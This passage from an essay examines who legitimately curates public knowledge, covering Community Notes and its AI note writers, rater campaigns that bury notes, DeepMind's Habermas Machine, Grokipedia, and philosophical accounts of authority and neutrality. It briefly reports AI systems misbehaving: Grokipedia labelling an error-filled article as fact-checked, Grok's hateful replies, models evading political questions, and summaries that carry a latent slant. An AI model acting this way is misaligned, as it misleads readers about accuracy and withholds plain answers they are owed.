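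The Community Writer may make this worse without anyone noticing. Its filters predict whether raters will approve of a note, and it discards most drafts before any rater sees them. In four weeks, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest list and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. Many of the other drafts were presumably poor. But if a filter rejected an accurate draft because it predicted that one side would dislike it, raters had no chance to show that the prediction was wrong.

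In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building her own AI note writer to correct election rumours. She has supported Community Notes since 2022, but she too concludes that consensus has limits.

Requiring agreement between opposed groups is easier to defend for notes than it would be for an encyclopedia. If raters can't agree on a note, X doesn't display it, and the post stays as its author wrote it. Wikipedia's editors have to write a first sentence for the Gaza article even while the two sides disagree.

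### Coordinated raters

Because a note needs support from both sides, either side can block it. If two of the right-leaning raters in the example changed their ratings of the bridging note to "not helpful", the right's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The score would drop from 0.5 to 0.3, and the note would disappear. Getting a false note displayed is harder, because the organisers would need accounts that the program places on both sides.

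People have tried to block notes. In a report for the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center described a conspiracy-minded Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. A note refuting the claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots earned a "helpful" verdict in about three hours. The channel's owner then asked subscribers to rate it "not helpful". The note lost that verdict about a day later. The Tow Center found at least twenty other similar appeals from that channel and one other.

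Notes also lose their status when ordinary raters arrive late and disagree, so the sequence doesn't prove that the campaign succeeded. But the arithmetic makes success plausible, particularly for a note that barely passed the threshold. X discounts some raters with poor records, which partly protects notes from new or careless accounts but less from experienced raters who normally behave well.

### Open data under one owner

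X publishes the algorithm's code, the notes and the anonymised ratings. De and colleagues downloaded the whole dataset and ran the main scoring step in under a day. Few institutions that decide what the public reads allow such a check. Meta and TikTok don't publish comparable data on their contributors, according to a public comment on the website of the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Outsiders therefore can't run the same check on Instagram.

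Being able to inspect the rules doesn't let contributors change them. X decides who may rate notes, sets the threshold and chooses which posts go to the AI writers. It has also become the main author of notes. DiResta reports that the six dominant AI writers belong to X. The headline of her October 16 briefing with Mantzarlis and Silverman said that X had handed fact-checking to the crowd, and "Then it became the crowd." R Street had already warned that a few anonymous AI operators might come to dominate the notes and introduce a consistent slant.

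Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer has no privileged access and that people still decide which notes appear. Its code and prompts are also public. This is a substantial safeguard against plainly partisan notes, and more than xAI has offered for Grokipedia. But raters can choose only among the notes they are shown. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human writers saw the AI note and were satisfied, but some may never have seen the post, or may have stopped trying to compete with faster software. The published code also can't show what Grok learned in training. The Community Writer's selection of claims to correct could still be slanted even if raters approved every note for good reasons.

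### The Habermas Machine

A group at Google DeepMind used agreement to draft texts, rather than to select among finished ones as Community Notes does. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker (who also co-authored the field test on X) and colleagues published the work in Science in October 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free public discussion can lead to rational agreement.

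British participants in small groups wrote their opinions on a policy question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted several statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

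The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements included the minority's criticisms while respecting the majority's position. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

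The 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. The system also had no step for checking facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have ended up with a clear and fair-minded statement of it. That matters less on the voting age, where people mostly disagree about values, than it would on vaccines.

X has since tried something similar in public. In its Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions up to early May. Revision raised the notes' scores between the first draft and the final version. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of value judgements. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, far below the rates for notes that people or AI wrote alone. Counting each revision separately may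 lower that percentage, but posts averaged fewer than two versions, so it can't account for the gap.

Collaborative notes mainly lacked raters. The median note had five, half of what a note effectively needs to appear. Participants in DeepMind's experiments had signed up to deliberate and took part in both rounds, whereas on X only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision had to persuade a mostly new set of raters. Contributors to collaborative notes also had more polarised rating records than those who rated ordinary notes. About three-quarters of the posts had no other note, which may mean that Grok was drafting for the posts on which agreement was hardest to find.

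## What could make curated knowledge legitimate

Contributors to Community Notes can rate a note or suggest a change, but X decides who may rate and what score a note needs. Every public reference divides these powers in some way, and the division affects what people can do about a mistake.

| Case | Who writes | Who can change the rules | Who can correct an entry | Public record | What readers can use instead |
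|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Volunteers | Volunteers, by consensus | Almost anyone, except on restricted pages | Edits and discussions | Britannica, Grokipedia, AI assistants |
| Grokipedia | Grok | SpaceXAI | Grok, after its own or a reader's suggestion | Suggestions and decisions, some mislabelled | Wikipedia and other encyclopedias |
| AI assistants and search summaries | A language model | The company | Nobody, once the user has the answer | None for most answers | Other assistants, ordinary search, original sources |
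| US court orders drafted with AI | A clerk using a model; the judge signs | Courts and Congress | The judge or a higher court | The docket, but not always the use of AI | Nothing, for the parties |
| El Salvador's AI tutors | Suppliers' models | The government and its suppliers | Not announced | No published instructions or audit | Teachers and textbooks |
| Public chatbots in China | Models from registered companies | The state, then the company | The company, after complaints or official orders | The regulations, but not most answers | Other chatbots under the same regulations |
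| Community Notes | Volunteers and AI writers | X | Raters, who can make a note appear or disappear | Notes, ratings and code | News reports and fact-checking sites |

Language models supply text in every row except Wikipedia's, so AI authorship can't explain the differences among the rest. A litigant can't choose another court, but she can challenge the order. Someone who dislikes a Grokipedia article has little power over it but can open Wikipedia instead. A Chinese user can complain about a chatbot, but only under the state's rules, which also bind every lawful domestic alternative.

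Most theories of legitimacy are about governments, whose court orders bind people. These theories need some adjustment before they apply to an encyclopedia article, which informs readers without obliging them to believe it.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate for a person if she does better at what she already has reason to do by following it than by relying on her own judgement. A patient who follows a pharmacist's instructions, for example, will usually avoid a dangerous combination of medicines more reliably than one who works it out alone. Raz called this the *service conception* of authority. The pharmacist's instruction replaces the patient's own guess instead of adding to it, which Raz called *pre-emption*. In *The Problem of Authority*, he acknowledges that many people found the account implausible, modifies parts of it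 and defends the rest.

Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) describes how philosophers still dispute whether an expert's word should replace a person's own evidence. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the question to AI systems. He thinks some of them can be *epistemic authorities*, sources that are much better placed than the user to know about a subject and can help her learn about it. He doesn't think they need beliefs to qualify.

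The main argument for deferring completely to a reference is that it has a better track record than the reader. If a reference is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a reader, judging independently, is right on 70%, they will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the reference will be right in about four-fifths of those disagreements. A reader who always follows the reference will score 90%, while one who overrules it in a randomly chosen fifth of the disagreements will score 86%.

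Real readers don't pick at random. Bill Adair knew better than Grokipedia whether he had won an award from Manhattan College, and he would have been foolish to defer. Lange therefore rejects complete deference and treats an AI system's answer as one reason among others. He lists four situations in which a user should withhold or reconsider deference:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system
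- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider

These conditions work well for Adair, and for a voter who sees a different deadline on the state's election website. They help much less when someone reads about the Seattle General Strike for the first time, has no evidence of her own, and doesn't know whether anyone has tested the system on labour history. Lange worries that AI systems also lack the signs, such as hesitation, that show people when a human expert has reached the limits of his knowledge. This claim is too broad for chatbots that often express doubt, but it fits Grokipedia, which labelled an article with 32 errors as fact-checked.

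*Experts or Authorities* (2024) objects that high accuracy can't give an AI system genuine expertise. This objection is weaker for simple facts such as the date of a treaty, which a reader could look up in a printed table that has no expertise either. It is stronger for decisions about what to emphasize. Deciding whether George Floyd's convictions belong in the first sentence of his entry, for example, takes some understanding of why people look him up, which error rates don't measure.

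### A closed encyclopedia with fewer mistakes

An encyclopedia could have half as many errors as Wikipedia, but an owner who publishes no edit history and accepts no corrections. On Raz's service conception, it could have authority for the reader with the question about the treaty, provided she can know that it is reliable. Raz himself set this condition, and Placani criticises the theory for it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

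The proviso is hard for a closed encyclopedia to meet. Outside researchers could check a thousand articles and publish the error rate, but that rate would apply only to the version they checked. The owner could have a model rewrite the articles the next night, or stop updating them without telling anyone, as xAI did with Grokipedia in April. So even if only results matter, the owner has to publish dated versions and announce when maintenance stops.

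Raz also made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. This explains why the two kinds of election question differ. A voter loses nothing by following a chatbot's directions to her polling place if they are reliable. But even a perfect ability to match voters to parties, which the Dutch test suggests is a long way off, would not give a chatbot the same authority over whom she votes for.

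The service conception can't explain why anyone should accept a single official text. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. Other critics hold that political authority requires a special connection between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or community membership could create one. Neither fits a reference work well, because a person who reads the AI summary above her search results hasn't consented to anything, and most Wikipedia readers take no part in its community.

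### A procedure that answers its critics

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund puts the objection to rule by experts this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, a procedure for making laws must do better than chance at reaching good decisions, and people with very different reasonable outlooks must be able to accept the case for it. Similarly, a jury's verdict binds the defendant even when it is wrong, but only because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth and follow rules that people can accept.

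A publisher whose articles are more accurate doesn't need anyone's permission to print them, because nobody has to obey an encyclopedia. Estlund's question becomes pressing when someone makes the text official, for example by putting the same AI tutor in every public school.

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, offers a test that fits reference works more closely. She argues that a community's conclusions deserve to count as knowledge only if the community has public places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares standards that critics can appeal to, and gives qualified people a roughly equal hearing. Wikipedia largely satisfies the first three conditions. It does less well on equal hearing, since editors can win long disputes by outlasting the others. Grokipedia has a form for criticism, and according to its log, Grok often accepted suggestions. But nobody got a decision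 from April to September, and critics still can't read the instructions that Grok applies.

AI can answer criticism quickly, though. Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars*, which defends Grokipedia as a rival to Wikipedia, describes two edits that its contributor suggested before the freeze. The first was to delete a few redundant words. Grok did so within a minute and gave a 229-word explanation, longer than most Wikipedia editors would write for such a small change. Grok also changed the second passage, but used better sources than the one he had offered, and he found the result persuasive.

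An explanation is less useful if there is no one to appeal to when it is wrong. Mehdizadeh and colleagues point out that a human editor who cites a source relies on its authority but remains responsible for choosing and interpreting it. They question whether a generative system can assert anything in the usual sense, because an assertion requires a speaker whom others can hold to account. No technical obstacle prevents SpaceXAI from naming someone on its staff as an editor who accepts that responsibility for Grokipedia, much as a judge accepts it for a clerk's draft.

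Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, extends the demand for justification to what he calls *algorithmic intermediaries*, such as search engines and social networks, which govern how their users deal with one another. He argues that good results alone can't justify this power, because it also matters how the company exercises it and whether the company is the right body to have it. He holds that those with such power owe explanations to the public as a whole, not just to each person an output affects. For a search company, that would mean publishing its rules for when to show AI summaries and how to pick their sources, which would help even people who never noticed a mistake.

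### When the participants are unrepresentative

Open procedures favour people with time to spare, who aren't representative of the public. Yasseri (2025), writing in The Conversation, cites research in which around 80% to 90% of English Wikipedia's editors identified as male. Quillette reports that Democratic editors outnumber Republican ones about three to one, and that newcomers who break an unfamiliar rule soon have their edits reversed.

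Elizabeth Anderson shows in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) that excluding people from decisions can make the decisions worse as well as unfair. She discusses community forestry groups in South Asia in which men made most of the decisions. Women gathered much of the firewood and knew things about the forest that the men didn't, and the groups' rules suffered because they left that knowledge out. A reference work can lose information in the same way. If few editors have been police officers, or have lived in Gaza or Israel, their discussion may be polite and still miss something that such a person would have noticed at once.

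Openness does make the gap easier to find. Researchers could measure Wikipedia's slant, mix of sources and treatment of senators because the records are public, and critics use their findings to argue for changes. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences which concludes that Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable". But a visible bias may last for years if nobody with a different view wants to spend time debating it on a talk page.

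Community Notes corrects for some of this by requiring approval from opposed raters, but that doesn't add views that neither camp holds. Yasseri and colleagues also found that notes cited Wikipedia more often than any other source except X itself. Agreement between opposed raters may therefore depend on text that a less balanced group wrote.

Another remedy is to choose some participants at random. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine worked with a representative sample of the British public, and Wikipedia could ask a similar panel to review a few long-running disputes each year. A random panel would know less about genocide law than the editors of the Gaza article do, so it would be better at judging whether a summary of expert opinion is fair than at writing one. Until somebody tries this, Wikipedia's procedure gives it a stronger claim to speak for the public than a company's private instructions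 would, but a weaker one than "anyone can edit" suggests.

### Rival encyclopedias

Perhaps nobody needs the right to settle a question for the public if no single reference settles it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a rejected opinion may be wholly or partly true, and that even a true belief becomes a dead dogma if nobody challenges it. He thought people become wise by comparing their opinions with other people's. On this view, the remedy for a slanted encyclopedia is to publish others that readers can compare with it.

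According to Quillette, earlier rivals copied Wikipedia's method but couldn't attract the volunteers it required. When Quillette's article appeared, Citizendium had eight active editors, Scholarpedia had one, and English Wikipedia had 291,274. An AI system doesn't need volunteers, so it can offer millions of articles from the start. It can also follow different rules about sources. Only three of the 28 sources in Wikipedia's article about Quillette came from the magazine itself, compared with 31 of 43 in Grokipedia's. Quillette prefers Grokipedia's ratio. Because a magazine can reliably describe its own views but is a poor judge of whether they are right, it helps readers to have both accounts.

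Quillette also claims that Grokipedia presents all sides of a controversy and lets readers decide. The comparison of politicians' biographies doesn't support this, since Republicans' articles became more one-sided. But the magazine calls Grokipedia inferior in its current form, describes how it evaluates sources as largely a black box, and accepts that people's biases can enter through its code.

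However, competition doesn't require each rival to be balanced. A defender of Mill could concede that Grokipedia is slanted and still value it for prompting Wikipedia's editors to re-examine their articles. There is some evidence of this effect, since Wikipedia biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart attracted more human edits.

### People who can't choose

Being able to choose a source protects readers only if they know they are choosing one. Grokipedia's ordinary web traffic is less than 1% of Wikipedia's, according to Quillette, but chatbots had cited it hundreds of thousands of times by March. Columbia Journalism Review reported that it also often appears in Google's search results. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an Iranian militia's pay has not chosen Grokipedia, and may have to open a link to learn where a claim came from.

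Reuse also weakens the comparison that Mill recommended. If two independent references each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, both will be wrong on about one in a hundred, so checking the second is useful. If the second copied its answers from the first, both will be wrong on one in ten, and checking will make the reader more confident without catching any errors. Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia, and most language models have learned from Wikipedia too, so there are far fewer independent accounts than products.

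Defenders of competition can reply that this is a problem of labelling. AI companies could name the source beside each claim and let users exclude Grokipedia, or Wikipedia, from their searches. That would restore a good deal of choice for adults willing to use such settings. It wouldn't help pupils whose school has picked the tutor, or people in China, where the lawful alternatives all follow Article 4.

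People described in an article can't escape its errors by reading something else, because other readers will still see them. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, recounts that his Grokipedia entry was accurate about his life but cited articles that didn't exist and described episodes that never happened. He attributes this to the system's strained search for conservative criticism of him. An experienced Wikipedia editor using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who had submitted over 100 suggestions to Grokipedia, then wrote to him and explained that one has to cite sources and try to persuade the AI.

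Wikipedia also limits what people can do about articles on themselves. Adair says he hasn't tried to improve the thin article about him because the conflict-of-interest policy prohibits people from editing their own biographies. But he can still report a mistake on the talk page, where editors other than the author can act on it. Any publisher of biographies owes its subjects a working way to correct falsehoods, however many rivals it has.

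### Declaring a standpoint

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no curator can avoid taking sides. A rule of neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance, and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Complete neutrality is also impossible to verify, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. Slanted training data makes neutrality harder still for AI. Models also pick words by probability, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a slanted answer.

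This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have no standpoint, but it doesn't show that all curators are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues agree, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single question, a model can refuse to answer, give related information without taking a position, present every reasonable view, or label its own slant. Across all its answers, a system can respond the same way to everyone, mirror each user's politics, or publish an account of its biases. The eighth is a market of systems with different slants.

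They rate each method for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and every method fails on at least one. Giving everyone the same answer does best in their ratings, failing only on control. Several of the other trade-offs have occurred in practice. Google gave up usefulness when it replaced many election summaries with links. Grok's replies to hateful posts in July 2025 showed the danger of mirroring users.

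If an encyclopedia presents every reasonable view, somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. The researchers had to make similar decisions in their own test, where they put political questions to four models and marked in advance what kind of answer each question should get. For statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a plain answer without balancing. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several sides in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are old, and the researchers call their preferred answers subjective. But deciding whether a model should treat human rights as settled requires the same kind of judgment that Wikipedia's editors had to make over Gaza, and techniques for balancing views can't replace that judgment.

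Since some slant will remain, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label". It would show a system's leanings on economic and social questions and its attitude to the establishment, and describe its training data and the people who built and tested it. Different countries would need different labels, and the researchers leave open who should decide what goes on them.

Labels can cover only slants that somebody has measured. A company can easily disclose the instructions it wrote, but it may not know about a latent bias, which can differ between topics such as labour history and immigration. Knowing about a bias also doesn't reliably protect people from it. Warnings reduced political persuasion in some experiments and had no effect in others, and a general suspicion of bias can make people reject accurate corrections.

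*Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes Larry Sanger's idea of building disclosure into the encyclopedia through parallel articles with declared viewpoints, and gives the example of one "pro-life" and one "pro-choice" entry on a subject related to abortion. Readers would know which side's account they were reading, but those who read only the article they agreed with would never see the other side's best evidence. Both articles would also need the same dates, laws and medical facts. Someone would still have to settle those, and declaring a viewpoint would not excuse getting them wrong.

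### Whether to aim for more trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her Reith Lectures of 2002 that people should try to place trust well, which means trusting what is trustworthy and nothing else. Companies and public bodies often say that they want to increase trust in AI, and she thinks this is the wrong aim. More trust is an improvement only if it goes to people and institutions that are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

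A publisher can fairly easily raise readers' trust without deserving it. Links made people trust AI search more even when the links were invented, and any publisher can add a fact-checked label. A company that judged its work by readers' confidence would have reason to add both. By O'Neill's standard, it should instead check whether confidence falls when the answers get worse. In the experiment with the video assistant, people stayed confident while most of their answers were wrong, so their confidence didn't reflect accuracy.

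O'Neill also warns that publishing more information won't help people who can't use it. Hardly any readers will download the ratings and code behind Community Notes, but releasing them is valuable because researchers and reporters, who have no stake in the answer, can. For ordinary readers, a short list of recent corrections at the top of an article would probably be more useful than a complete archive.

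### Accurate text that changes opinions

GPT-4o's default summaries of the two protests shifted readers' opinions slightly, even though the statements in them were accurate and the model hadn't been instructed to persuade. Whether this wrongs the readers depends partly on what counts as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The default summaries weren't manipulative by that definition, because nobody was trying to change readers' opinions.

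Changing a reader's opinion isn't a harm in itself, either. A person who learns why Seattle's workers went on strike may become more sympathetic to strikes, and may be right to. She would have grounds for complaint if the text left out something she would have wanted to weigh, but any short history leaves things out. A historian who chose the facts honestly for their importance hasn't wronged her, even if another good historian would have chosen differently.

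Whether the influence is legitimate depends on what a company does and conceals, so the size of the shift can't settle it alone. In the same experiment, summaries written with conservative instructions moved average opinion about as much as the default ones did, in the other direction. If a company gave its customers the conservative version and hid the instructions, it would be manipulating them, even if every sentence were true. Customers who got the default version would have a similar experience, but no one would have deceived them.

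Manipulation may not require intent, however. Michael Klenk (2022) argues that it is a kind of carelessness: influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. A developer that trains a model only to please its users, and never checks its histories for slant, comes close to this. Even on a stricter definition of manipulation, the developer is negligent if it has good reason to expect a slant and doesn't test for one. Shu and colleagues' results are public, so developers of current models can no longer say that nobody had thought of the possibility, although the size of any slant in those models is unknown.

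A model's scale adds a concern that no individual reader could raise. One teacher who is slightly too sympathetic to striking workers has little effect on a country, and the teacher in the next town may lean the other way, but a single model can give the same emphasis to millions of people. The influence may also extend beyond opinions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), from Google, cites research suggesting that AI systems are starting to affect which words people choose. Nobody is wronged by picking up a word, but if an accident of training moves a whole public in one direction, fewer people will be left who would notice.

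A developer that finds such a slant has to decide what to do about it, and there is no neutral text to restore. If it retrains the model so that summaries of strikes move readers less to the left, the new emphasis is a deliberate editorial choice, even if the reasons for it are good. The developer then owes the public an explanation of what it changed and why, as it would for any other instruction, so that a historian who preferred the earlier emphasis can challenge its reasoning.
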